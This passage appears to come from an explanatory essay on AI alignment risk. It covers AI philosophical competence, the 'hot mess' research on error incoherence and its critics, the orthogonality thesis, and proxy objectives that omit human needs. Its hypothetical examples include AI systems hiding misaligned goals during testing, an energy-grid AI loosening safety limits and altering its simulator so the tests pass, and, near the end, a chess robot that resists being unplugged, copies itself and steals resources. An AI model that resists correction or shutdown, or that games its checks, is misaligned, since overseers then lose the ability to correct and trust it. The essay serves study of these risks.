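Faster thinking would help with philosophy as well as technology, so AI could either widen the gap between them or narrow it. Shah suspected that AI might narrow it, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so leave more room for improvement there, but he called this intuition extremely fragile. Dai has since suggested that AI could speed up philosophy much more than science, because scientists have to wait for experiments. That would help only if the system could tell good arguments from bad ones.

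Christiano's reply is more convincing for errors that build up slowly than for a single irreversible act, such as burning the world's harvest, which a system could carry out in its first year.

### Would philosophical skill come with general ability?

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that a superintelligence could turn out to be able to do philosophy without being rewarded for getting it right. Evolution made our ancestors intelligent for other reasons, and they became able to do some philosophy too. He thinks it about 60 per cent likely that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He rates today's models above most undergraduates at philosophy and somewhat below doctoral students.

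Adelstein isn't sure that the skill would come by default. Careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent, so a system that started from the wrong intuitions would end up with consistent but wrong beliefs. For example, a system that cared only about tonnes of grain could have consistent views about ethics.

Adelstein discusses two ways to help. In one, philosophers train AIs that are slightly better at philosophy than they are, those AIs train better ones, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But errors could build up. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking persuasive nonsense for good philosophy, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is about 40 per cent. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein about the idea for Forethought, doubted that it would work as well as it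 needs to.

The other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligences that reason by different rules, find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those rules on questions whose answers can't be checked. The plan makes good use of feedback from science, but two sets of rules could do equally well in physics and forecasting and still disagree about whether animals matter as much as people. The developers would also have to keep several superintelligences under control before they knew whether any of them reasoned well about ethics.

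Adelstein's more modest claim is easier to defend. He thinks AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't find them. If so, a superintelligence might be less likely than a government with the same power to make a philosophical mistake.

### What would make an AI wiser?

According to *Clarifying 'wisdom'* (DiGiovanni, 2025), people disagree about what counts as a catastrophic mistake, and no test can show who is right. This is a problem for the appealing policy of making AIs wiser before they do anything irreversible in unfamiliar territory. For example, the system that burned the harvest for a tiny chance of 10³⁰ tonnes made the right decision by its own rule. Losing the crop was a bad outcome by that rule, but the system would still make the same decision again.

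DiGiovanni uses a conversation between two copies of an extremely capable AI to illustrate the problem. One copy trusts its principles because they have led to accurate predictions. The other asks why that is a reason to trust them on questions where nobody can check the answer. They decide to look up what their developers thought and idealise those views, but find that they don't know what "idealise" means.

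People can't simply leave this problem to the AIs, because the first AIs they trust with it will shape the views of the ones that follow. An AI could also get stuck with an early definition of wisdom. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI commits itself to doing whatever a perfectly wise version of itself would have wanted. It defines "wise" in terms of Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with probabilities and updating them on evidence. Later it decides that Bayesian reasoning isn't the whole of rationality, but its commitment still binds it to the old definition.

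A system might avoid the worst mistakes without a complete theory of wisdom. Adelstein suggests trusting AIs where very different methods lead them to the same answer. A system that needed such agreement before every irreversible act would leave the harvest alone, because hardly any method except unlimited maximising would lead to burning it. This protection would fail if all the methods missed the same problem. It could also do harm when waiting causes irreversible damage, as it would during a famine.

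Letting people overrule the system is another safeguard, but they may be less wise than it is. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that an AI that accepts correction would often have to accept it from people who are wrong about very important matters. For irreversible acts, that risk seems acceptable if people can only veto what the system proposes. People who wrongly forbid the release of a microbe can change their minds next year, but if they can also order the system to release it against its advice, their mistakes may be permanent.

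## Are the failures of more capable systems erratic or consistent?

Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems will fail consistently or erratically. The crop system that burned the world's harvest for a promise of 10³⁰ tonnes would do so again whenever it received such an offer, because its decision rule requires it. An erratic system might burn a harvest because of one slip in a long chain of reasoning, then choose correctly on the next nine attempts.

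Whether failures are erratic or consistent matters even if both kinds are equally common. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system each manage one region's crops, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of ruining its harvest this year. If their failures are erratic and independent, about ten regions lose their crops and the rest can feed them. If all the copies make the same mistake whenever one does, there is a 1 per cent chance that every harvest fails at once. The expected loss is ten harvests in both cases, but only the shared mistake would be likely to cause a global famine.

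Erratic failures resemble industrial accidents, which can kill many people but aren't directed at a goal. Consistent failures can look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, and a system that pursues a goal steadily can plan around people who try to stop it. Consistent failures may also be harder to predict. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that an erratic system will show its faults at every stage of development, while a system with a subtly wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with what people want. The remedies also differ. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) recommends better models for tasks that a system can't do, and tighter constraints on its behaviour for tasks that it completes on some runs but not others.

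### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the target, and variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around that average. If error means the average squared distance from the target, then

error = bias² + variance.

Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / error.

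Suppose a crop system chooses a dose of fertiliser, and 0 stands for the right dose. In each of ten runs, it chooses 3 kilograms too much. The average is 3, so the squared bias is 9, and the variance is 0 because every run gives the same result. The error is 9 and the error incoherence is 0.

If five runs instead give 3 kilograms too much and five give 3 too little, the average is right and the bias is zero. Every result is still 3 kilograms away from the average, so the variance is 9. The error is 9 again, but the error incoherence is now 1. Most real cases fall in between. If eight runs give 3 kilograms too much and two give 3 too little, the average is 1.8 too high, the squared bias is 3.24 and the variance is 5.76, so the error incoherence is 0.64.

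A consistent error can be a capability error rather than the result of a wrong goal. A system that is aiming for the right dose but has learned the wrong figure for the soil will also arrive at 3 every time.

### The "hot mess" survey

Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. His main example is people, who are the cleverest animals and constantly undermine their own plans. To test the idea, he recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed 60 things, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal could explain each thing's behaviour. Nobody ranked both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis.

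In what Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot experiment, raters judged the more intelligent living creatures, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He also noted that a clever creature may look incoherent only because people don't understand its plans.

Even if the raters were right, less coherent agents aren't necessarily less dangerous. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that reported the survey, pointed out that the reassuring conclusion assumes an agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently than the other does. That assumption looks false, since people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently.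 If ability grows tenfold while the coherent share halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

### Measuring language models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) replaced these opinions with measurements. The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model tried each task about 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the team mainly used a version of the decomposition that compares probabilities instead of squared distances.

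The clearest result was that models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. In the software tasks, incoherence rose with the number of actions. Models think longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To check, the team compared attempts at the same question that had more reasoning than the median with those that had less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more erratic.

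Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed equally erratic or became somewhat more so, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more erratic with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

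The team also tested goal pursuit in a small artificial setting by training models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The models ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model then had to descend the function on its own for 2,048 steps. As models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger models ended up close to the target on average but still scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

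Averaging several attempts made errors less erratic. In theory, averaging *n* independent attempts divides the variance by *n* and leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias and the variance are both 1, averaging 16 attempts cuts error incoherence from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. The team confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls this way. They warned that averaging is often impractical for real-world actions, because a system can't undo an action and try again. A crop system could still plan a release 32 times and act once, which would remove some erratic errors from the plan. But if its only objective were tonnage, averaging would make it plan to clear villages more consistently.

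### The critics and the reply

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error incoherence ignores how large the errors are. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The squared bias is one trillionth, so the error incoherence is within about a billionth of 1, the maximum, even though the model is nearly perfect. RobertM asked why such a score should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently work against people.

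Sohl-Dickstein replied that it would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary between copies and over time. This is reasonable for an AI takeover, which would probably require many copies to work together for a long time. It is less reassuring for a single irreversible act, such as releasing a microbe, which takes only one bad run.

The two also disagreed about deceptive systems, which behave well until they have a chance to do otherwise. Sohl-Dickstein counts their behaviour as bias, since they consistently aim at an outcome people don't want. But RobertM pointed out in the comments that such a system would look erratic and friendly during testing. If it hides its goal, its only errors in the tests are random slips, so its measured error incoherence is close to 1.

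RobertM also argued that in most of the comparisons by size, the larger models' errors were as consistent as the smaller models' or more so. For Gemma 3, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that intelligence and error incoherence rose together in two of the three main settings, but those two are the survey and the artificial test with tiny models. RobertM objected that the smaller models in the artificial test missed the target because they lacked ability, so their errors can't show how a system with a wrong goal would fail. The remaining setting, which used actual language models, gave the mixed result.

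RobertM's broadest complaint was that nothing in the experiments supports conclusions about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein defended the attempt because trends in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. That is a good argument for measuring, but the trend with size wasn't clear enough to extend. One commenter who defended the research thought it was "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI would be more prone to confusion than to scheming. The commenter reasoned that a very able system with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it, so its failures should look consistent.

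A second critic accepted that longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors but questioned the explanation. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long argument can probably make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would give a wider range of answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. The experiments can't rule this out. Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less erratic in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which doesn't fit well with the idea that longer reasoning itself makes errors more erratic.

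One of the paper's authors conceded part of the criticism in the comments on RobertM's post. The author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had studied, which was whether a model's errors repeat from one attempt to the next. The word has other senses. *Latent Coherence* (2026) separates models whose probability estimates change with the wording of a question from models that are consistent but incoherent in the ordinary sense, because their estimates contradict each other in the same way under every wording.

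Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the paper's accompanying blog post, which he said the team had put together too hastily. In the original post, Hägele and colleagues called the results "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of untrained goals. In the revised post, they call the results "a piece of evidence" and use the narrower term "error incoherence". They also now write that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors, rather than that it doesn't imply "supercoherence". But in the paper's revised abstract, they still suggest that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

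### Newer models and other measures

Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues re-examined the comparisons of models by size in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They found that the measure, error incoherence, can rise simply because a model gets more questions right. They ran the original team's code on invented answers. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, because its only error is a departure from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right one once scores 0.125.

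A model's error incoherence over a whole test is roughly the number of answers that differ from its most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to 50 of them and gets the other 50 right eight times out of ten. That makes 100 answers that differ from the most common one and 600 wrong answers, for a score of about 0.17. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to only ten questions and gets the other 90 right nine times out of ten. It has 90 differing answers and 190 wrong answers, for a score of about 0.47. The larger model's error incoherence is nearly three times as high, even though it changes its answer less often.

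The original measure is right that the larger model's remaining errors are more erratic, but a rising score doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic overall. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

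They also tested 16 newer and older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. Each model answered each of 175 short questions 20 times, and another AI model grouped the answers to each question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. The same kind of training had led GPT-4o to say that AI should enslave humans. When they asked the GPT-4.1 version who it was, its 20 answers fell into five incompatible identities. This inconsistency makes it a poor stand-in for a system with a stable wrong goal, although some of the inconsistency may reflect lost ability, because it also became worse at arithmetic problems.

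Graham and colleagues chose questions with clear answers and gave the models no tools, so they didn't test the long tasks on which the earlier team found the most erratic errors. They don't claim to have shown that the newest models are coherent.

Other measures of consistency give conflicting results on the effect of size. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models gave more stable answers when researchers reworded a question. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, the coherence of models' preferences did not track their size. Some kinds of inconsistency grow with size. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether models give a broad statement, such as that a field contains wheat, at least as high a probability as a more specific one, such as that it contains winter wheat. The smallest Gemma 3 model tended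 to give the broader statement the higher probability, by 0.17 on average, but the largest gave the more specific one the higher probability, by 0.24. The largest model's error looks more systematic than random.

Consistent behaviour is also weak evidence of correctness on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by AI agents built on four models. Agents that took nearly the same steps on every run of a task were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, against 41 to 65 per cent for agents whose steps varied a lot. But on the hardest tasks, consistent agents were wrong in 52 of 61 cases. Those tasks were defined by their low success rate, so many failures were expected. Still, someone who reran an agent and saw it do the same thing each time could easily have trusted a wrong answer.

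### What the measurements can predict

The strongest evidence comes from long tasks with a known right answer. On these, the same system often fails in different ways on different runs, so repeated trials and independent checks should catch many of its errors. Estimating the danger of an irreversible act also requires knowing the total chance of failure, which error incoherence does not measure.

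Hägele and colleagues chose tasks for which they believed the training objective was right, so their experiments can't show how often a system will have a wrong one. They divide bias into a part that arises when a system fails to learn its training objective and a part that arises when that objective differs from what people want. Greater ability can shrink the first part and the variance, but not the second part, so they worry that the second part would come to dominate wherever the training objective is wrong. For example, if the variance falls from 9 to 0.09 as a system improves, while the squared bias from a badly chosen objective stays at 1, error incoherence drops from 90 per cent to about 8 per cent. A crop system trained only to maximise tonnage would therefore disregard the villagers more consistently as it became more capable.

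## How does an objective that leaves people out lead to harm?

A crop system that valued only tonnage would disregard the villagers, but some philosophers doubt that a superintelligence could have such a narrow objective. They think anything clever enough to run the world's farms would also see that people matter and act on it. If they are right, much of the danger from a badly chosen objective disappears.

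### Can high intelligence go with any goal?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a highly intelligent system could have a goal that leaves people out. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal, meaning one a system pursues for its own sake, is compatible with almost any degree of intelligence. (Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other.) By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A system could have enormous skill of this kind and use it to count grains of sand. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system with a strong desire to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

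The thesis can hold even if there are moral truths. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony the next day over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning is the ability that would make a superintelligence powerful.

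The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people slide from it to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely, which is a fair criticism of anyone who does so. Today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and Amodei thinks they pick up humanlike motives from it. The thesis gives a reason not to assume that a superintelligence would care about people, but it doesn't establish how likely one is to care.

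### Would a superintelligence question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater, to escape human control. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reconsider their goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

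Müller and Cannon's main example is a greatly improved program for the board game Go. A program that has no information about anything beyond the board is no threat to anyone. To be dangerous, it would have to think more widely and realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think that widely couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

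Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system can consider a claim without accepting it. The Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but its only standard for answering is the number of games it wins. Like the "realistic" chess agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, it would use its current goal to evaluate a new one, so it would normally keep the goal it has.

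In exceptional cases, an AI's goal can give it a reason to change that goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI orders a paperclip-making system to care about ecosystems instead. It threatens to destroy the system and every paperclip it can find if the system refuses, and promises to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The system changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

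A biologist asked Häggström why such a clever system couldn't look past its narrow standard and see that ecosystems really are worth more. He answered that a system that did so must have had a different goal all along, such as "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this is slightly circular, because it assumes a system can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would be able to reconsider its goals, but they don't show that it would end up valuing people. They also say that they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

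### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Objective moral truths would protect people only if a superintelligence could discover them and if knowing them made it act on them. Philosophers disagree about each step. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics. It found that 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist, but only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate the person making them. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks moral realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

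Dung argues that even both views together wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Internalists have long had to explain people, perhaps including psychopaths, who talk sensibly about right and wrong but feel no urge to do what is right. They usually say that such people use moral words without making real moral judgements. They could say the same of a superintelligence that wrote excellent papers on ethics and then killed everybody. Internalism could therefore be true without preventing the killing, because the superintelligence would not have sincerely believed that killing was wrong.

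Dung also discusses a more practical argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. A system would then normally acquire both as it became more intelligent. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from having moral goals. This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but Railton's suggestion is about what training would usually produce. Dung points out that developers can already train systems to maximise almost any score very well, including pointless ones. He leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's abilities that way, or whether learning them would restrict its goals.

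Even a moral superintelligence might not spare people. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book that supposes pleasure is the only thing that matters. If that were true, a superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for this, so the matter in them would be converted too.

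### How optimisation uses up what the objective omits

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Stephen Hawking, who compared a superintelligence to a hydroelectric project manager who floods an anthill because it lies in the valley the project needs.

Suppose a region has 10 units of land, of which *a* units grow wheat and *b* units hold homes, wells and everything else people need. People need both kinds of land, so let the true value of a given split be √(*a* × *b*). The crop system's proxy objective rewards only *a*.

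| Wheat (*a*), which is also the proxy score | Homes and other needs (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the region starts with 2 units of wheat, the system helps people at first, and the true value rises until wheat covers half the land. Then it falls. At 8 units people are no better off than when they started, and at 10 they have nowhere to live. The proxy score rises the whole way, so anyone who watched only the score would see steady progress. The damage also speeds up, because the true value falls by 1 point as wheat goes from 5 units to 8, and by the remaining 4 points as wheat takes the last 2 units.

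Giving people's needs a small weight in the objective may not change what the system does. If the objective is *a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* is the amount of land used for wheat and *b* is the amount used for homes, each unit of land moved from homes to wheat still adds 0.9 to the system's score, so it still turns all the land over to wheat.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several things, called attributes, which compete for limited resources, and the system's objective includes only some of them. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at the lowest level it can reach. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something its objective rewards, and get a higher score. It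 would therefore not have settled yet.

How much people lose depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall and on whether anything else can make up for them. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a company ranks posts for its users. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the ranking system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, then revenue and engagement each end up at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The total is then about 14, a loss of about 30 per cent, which is bad but not catastrophic.

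Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. For every level of value, all the physically possible states that are at least that good must lie within fixed limits. People then can't stay at any level while one attribute keeps falling, because gains elsewhere eventually stop making up for the loss. An omitted attribute that can fall far enough will therefore bring total value below any given level. Safe drinking water is plausibly such an attribute, since no possible amount of wheat would compensate people for having no safe water.

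*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that this argument doesn't assume an AI would seek power as a means to its goal. The system only has to be good at its job and have access to resources that people need.

### An objective that mentions everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including everything people value in an AI's objective may not be enough to prevent harm. Its example is an AI that buys ingredients for a restaurant and cooks the meals. The AI's objective rewards both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and the AI has accurate figures for each. If the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the AI may buy the cheapest food it can find and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

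They prove that this can happen whenever one of the efficient states is terrible for people. A state is efficient if nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. For any efficient state, however lopsided, some objective rewards every attribute and still leads to that state. In the land example, every division of the 10 units is efficient, including the one that leaves no room for homes.

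The form of the objective matters as well as the weights. Suppose the builders of the crop system know that people need both kinds of land but badly misjudge the balance, and use *a*⁰·⁹ × *b*⁰·¹. This score drops to zero if either kind of land runs out, so the system stops at 9 units of wheat. The true value is then 3, which is poor but much better than the zero that results from using *a* + 0.1*b*.

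Testing an objective against people's judgements may not reveal the problem. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI controls two switches and two trains are approaching. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these causes a crash. The AI gives the first three the same ratings as people do, but it rates the crash at 1. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so an AI could agree with people on 99.9999 per cent of them and still prefer a crash to every other setting. If people checked 10,000 settings at random, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the disagreement.

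But Cross and colleagues built these objectives to be as bad as possible, and they stress that a catastrophic objective can exist without being likely. They expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to suit people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce, and their model doesn't cover that. The results show that a good test score can't rule out a disaster when the system will search every possibility for the highest score.

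### Random actions and random goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that disaster is the normal result when a capable enough system pursues a consequentialist objective. Such an objective scores outcomes and ignores how the system brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold somewhere between two values. The first, the contemporary value, is the best that anyone can expect from behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, and life would go on as before. The second, the primordial value, is the expected value when a superintelligent robot understands the world perfectly but has a random objective, such as a score that an untrained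 network gives to camera images. Marklund and colleagues take this value to be close to zero. The robot would rearrange the world to produce the images with the highest scores, and very few rearrangements would leave people alive and well.

In this model, random actions are harmless because great harm usually takes many steps in the right order. A robot that moves at random will never build a factory, let alone cover a continent with factories. A system that optimises a random objective is dangerous because it can carry out every step and has no reason to choose a result that people could tolerate.

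Their definition of catastrophe covers more than mass death or permanent loss of control. If someone sets the threshold only slightly below the current value, a moderate setback counts as one.

Their main example is an AI that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, people keep running the grid as they do now. If it acts at random, it probably won't produce a code change that anyone accepts. Suppose instead that it is superintelligent and its objective rewards it for fewer outages and for code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down for protection when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Outages fall and the tests look fine, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

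The company could easily forbid both tricks once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can rule out any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How much would designers have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues measure the difficulty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They prove that a safe objective has to contain at least

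(1 / *p*) × *D*

bits of information about what people want. Here *D* reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The other quantity, *p*, is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. Designers don't know beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, so they need a long list of safe ones to fall back on, and 1/*p* is roughly the length of the list.

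In the simplest case every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If a fraction *s* of outcomes is safe, and designers want the system to reach a safe one with probability *t*, then

*D* = *t* log₂(*t* / *s*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*) / (1 − *s*)).

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and designers want 99 per cent reliability, *D* is about 9.8 bits. If the chance of attaining any particular outcome is also one in a billion, the objective has to contain at least 9.8 billion bits, or about 1.2 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

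Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers, with one outcome for the energy-grid AI possibly taking terabytes to specify and the list perhaps needing millions or billions of outcomes. For *D* to reach a terabyte, only about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion could be safe. This is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of everything the AI will ever observe, because nearly all possible records are gibberish. But nobody could bring about most of that gibberish, and the proof assumes that you can't learn anything about which outcomes are good from knowing which are attainable.

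The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help to predict the value of any other, which is the least realistic part of the model. Anyone who learns that people would hate a famine in India can infer that they would hate one in Brazil. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where a system can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and argue that the list could be just as long. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. A system that had learned human values from millions of books might need far less information from its designers than the bound implies, but it would still have to apply those values correctly in situations that no book describes.

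### Stopping short of the maximum

If too much optimisation is the problem, people could limit it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information designers can supply, some objective combined with some limit on optimisation gives people more than the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof needs one mild condition, that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Their limit works like a penalty for straying from harmless baseline behaviour. Developers do something similar when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its original version, or stop its training early.

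In the land example, a system that starts with 2 units of wheat and stops at 5 raises the true value from 4 to 5. The law guarantees that a good combination exists but gives designers no way to find it, and the wheat score doesn't show that the system should stop at 5. If the region had started with 5 units of wheat, any increase would have done harm.

Cross and colleagues favour a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one. Suppose a system has 10,000 plans, and the highest-scoring one would cause a catastrophe. An ordinary maximiser would choose it. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent would choose it one time in a hundred. That is a big improvement for a single decision, but over 100 such decisions the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

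Tight limits could also make a superintelligence less useful. People want one because it could do things they don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and a limit that prevents a disaster could also prevent the cure. Marklund and colleagues accept this and describe reducing the risk without losing capability as an open problem.

### Systems that imitate people or accept correction

The argument for catastrophe is strongest when a system optimises almost perfectly, its designers judge it only by outcomes, and its objective never changes. Real systems may not meet these conditions.

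Falling a little short of perfect optimisation doesn't help much. At 9.9 units of wheat, or 99 per cent of the maximum score, the true value is about 1, a fifth of what it could be. A system that isn't trying to maximise anything would depart further from the model. Some researchers expect advanced AI to act on a jumble of habits that training rewarded in different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such a system would probably still learn to plan, because planning is useful, and that habits which training selects for their usefulness can be dangerous too. This shows that a system of habits could do harm, but not that it would push one quantity to its limit, as the theorems require.

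Training a system to imitate people rewards it for acting as they do, rather than only for outcomes. A system that copied good farmers wouldn't clear a village, because good farmers don't, but it might not farm much better than they do. Developers therefore train language models to imitate human writing first, and then reward them for getting results. The more the second stage changes a model's behaviour, the less protection the imitation gives.

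Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that today's development methods produce, but a finished model may not pursue the objective it was trained on. They acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and release a model that no longer learns, and that such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It might still behave as if it were. They leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

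Correction is the most promising of these departures from the model. Suppose the people in the land example reward wheat until it covers 6 units, then reward homes until they cover 6, and keep switching. The true value never falls below 4.9, even though both objectives are badly incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, regular updates like this can benefit people even under pessimistic assumptions about how the system behaves between updates. Marklund and colleagues add that a system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from its surroundings, so its designers wouldn't have to foresee everything.

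Wiener warned that correction works only if people notice the harm in time. If wheat spreads by one unit a year, a yearly review is enough to save the homes, but if it spreads by one unit an hour, the homes are gone by the end of the first day. The system also has to accept its new objective. A system whose only objective is wheat has a reason to resist the change, because it will get less wheat if people start rewarding homes.

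## Why might a system treat people as obstacles?

For a system whose only goal is wheat, resisting correction is an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Many researchers think almost any objective would give a superintelligence instrumental goals that bring it into conflict with people.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot could also use money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

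Omohundro doubted that builders could just forbid such behaviour, because an intelligent system would treat each barrier as a problem to solve. For example, if they gave a robot a revulsion against altering its own code, it might build a second system to do that work for it.

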